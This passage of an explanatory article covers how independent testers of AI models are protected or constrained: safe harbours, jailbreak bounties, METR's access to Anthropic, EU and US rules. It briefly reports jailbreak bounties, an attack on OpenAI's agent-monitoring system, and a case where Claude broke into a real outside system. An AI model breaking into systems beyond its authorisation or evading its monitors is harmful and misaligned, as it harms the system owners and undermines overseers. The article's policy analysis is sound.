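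The statement doesn't cover systems that belong to third parties. If a bank adopted it, the bank could authorise tests of its customer-service chatbot but could not waive the usage policy of the company that supplied the underlying model, so the lab would need permission from both.

The main gap in HackerOne's text is that it contains no promise about accounts. In effect, HackerOne has standardised the legal half of the 2024 proposal but not the technical half. A tester could argue that a developer which has waived a rule can't close an account for breaking it, but that argument fails if the developer's terms also let it close accounts for other reasons, or for none.

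Adopting either statement is voluntary. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account in May 2026, or 29 per cent, had adopted the older statement on security research. The audit doesn't cover the AI statement or name the adopters, so a tester has to check the developer's own programme page before relying on either statement.

### Bounties and research access programmes

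A bug bounty pays outsiders who report faults, and usually includes a safe harbour. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to pursue people for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy, and gives their research a limited exemption from its site policies. It also won't give a researcher's name to an affected third party without written permission.

In 2024, AI developers' bounties mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. Some have since paid for jailbreaks. In August 2024, Anthropic offered selected participants up to $15,000 for a new method that defeated its safeguards across many subjects. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got past its safeguards on biology, and required the people it accepted to sign a confidentiality agreement.

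A bounty pays for finding a single serious fault, so a measurement such as the university lab's figure of 3 per cent would probably earn nothing, although the public could learn more from it than from one successful attack. A bounty hunter also has no reason to report that 500 attacks failed, even though those failures are useful evidence that a safeguard works.

Research access programmes suit measurement better. The developer gives approved researchers free credits and sometimes more access to the model than customers get. Longpre and colleagues found that applicants to these programmes often weren't told they had been rejected. Colleagues of theirs also had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. That is weak evidence of favouritism, but favouritism is hard to disprove when a programme gives no reasons for rejection.

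| | Who chooses the tester | What the tester may study | Who controls publication | If the developer objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour proposed in 2024 | Nobody, or an independent body | Any behaviour the usage policy forbids | The tester, after a delay for details of flaws | Independent review, or a court |
| HackerOne's AI statement | Nobody, if the programme is open | The adopter's own AI systems | Not stated | It can't sue over protected research but may close the account |
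| Bug bounty for jailbreaks | Often the developer | A set target | Often the developer | It can refuse payment or end participation |
| Research access programme | The developer | The approved project | Depends on the agreement | It can refuse or withdraw access |

### METR's work inside Anthropic

Some testers negotiate their own terms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the organisation asked people not to describe that work as an audit.

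METR has since obtained better terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could withdraw at any point and redact non-public information about themselves, but METR did not ask for their approval when it sent them the draft a week before publication.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment, desks and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into those categories.

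METR's next review, published five days later, began under older and stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. They worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic removed nothing, even though the reviewers judged its report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A company may therefore allow criticism it could suppress. But readers know this only because METR published the terms, and a veto could still discourage a more cautious evaluator from writing harsh criticism.

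#### What Anthropic withheld in November

The November assessment involved much more access and many more redactions. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but provided free use of its models. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

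Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

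Readers know METR's conclusion and roughly how much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This is a serious limit because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even so, the access produced information that no outside tester could have obtained. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called it plausible that the speedup had passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have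 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An outside review can also change what a developer does. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and it expected the company to revise the public version. In August, while collecting records of its cybersecurity tests for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its own search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these records showed a fourth case in which Claude had broken into a real outside system.

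#### How independent an invited evaluator can be

In September 2026, a month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges's reasons were that METR has too few staff, that its employees are too close to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of them.

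The objection about staff may weaken, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Social ties are harder to remove, because the people who understand these models well enough to evaluate them often know the people who build them. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company, but friendships can also affect judgement. The strongest objection is that the evaluators' authority can be revoked. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

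Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could confirm or reject. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop better standards. Her argument applies to the November assessment, in which the public got the verdict without most of the evidence.

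METR has tried to limit this problem by reviewing the redactions as well as the reports. In March 2026, it read the full version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Readers therefore have an outside opinion on the redactions, though they still have to trust METR.

### European powers and the code of practice

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a power that no private tester has. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies with the Act, if the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can fine a developer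 that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models apply from August 2026.

The Commission's power under Article 92 comes from legislation, so a ban on reverse engineering in the developer's terms doesn't limit it. The EU Software Directive, by contrast, protects only people with a right to use a copy of a program. The university lab can't invoke Article 92 itself. It could send its findings to the AI Office or apply to become one of the Commission's experts, but the Commission would then choose the test, and confidentiality rules would restrict what the lab could publish.

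The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, does more for private testers. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators when they assess the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

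After a model's release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

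This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. It covers account bans as well as lawsuits, and it limits the developer's control over publication, which HackerOne's text doesn't do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta refused. The code's weakness is that each developer publishes its own criteria for who qualifies and selects the evaluators, and the code doesn't define an "adequate" number. A lab that opens an ordinary account without applying can't assume that the promise covers it. The code is also voluntary, although a signatory that ignored it would find it harder to show that it complied with the Act.

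### The White House accord and American bills

The United States relies more on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, several of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The auditors are due by 31 December 2026.

Companies will have to choose auditors even though, as Cotra points out, nobody has settled how to measure some of the most serious risks. Starting early isn't necessarily bad, since auditors can help find out what is worth checking. But a company that selects and pays its own auditor has reason to prefer a sympathetic one, and the auditor has reason to keep the client happy. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public funding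 would make an evaluator less dependent on the company, but not if the company could still end the evaluator's access.

American bills have mostly sought to protect people other than independent AI testers. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2023 to give researchers access to data from large social media platforms and protect some of their data collection from lawsuits. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect people who work for AI companies and report dangers, much as California's law already does for some employees. Neither bill would prevent a developer from suing or banning an outside lab for testing its chatbot.

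Legislators could start from the 2024 model language and HackerOne's text when drafting such a law. Unlike a company's promise, a statute could protect testers from every developer and let a court decide whether they acted in good faith. It could also void publication bans in institutions' contracts, as the Consumer Review Fairness Act already does for individuals. Requiring a company to keep an account open would be harder, because legislators would have to decide how much dangerous material a private business must generate for someone who claims to be a tester.

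### Auditors and testers the developer did not choose

An auditor with a developer's cooperation can examine things that customers never see, such as training records, unreleased models and internal monitoring. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from another organisation had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. The university lab couldn't have run that test from a paid account.

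A tester the developer didn't choose can also pick a subject the developer would rather avoid, use the product as customers receive it, and publish without sending it a draft. Other labs can repeat the test, which few people could do with an assessment based on confidential records. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare and that repeating one may require the model's weights.

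Hiring an auditor doesn't change the terms for anyone else. Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't permit the university lab to send jailbreaks to Claude. The White House accord doesn't waive any company's usage policy, so a developer could fully comply with the accord and still close the lab's account.

The lab's safest course is to get written permission before it sends the first prompt. The permission should name the account, so that automated monitoring doesn't shut the account down, and should cover the 500 jailbreaks as well as the ordinary questions. It should also let the lab publish after a fixed period, even if the developer dislikes the result. A developer that wants to avoid surprises might agree to publication after 30 or 90 days if it can see the findings early.

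Asking permission is also risky because, if the developer refuses, the lab can no longer claim that it thought the test was allowed, and the developer knows which account to watch. But the refusal could help the lab later if the developer had let a friendly evaluator run the same prompts.
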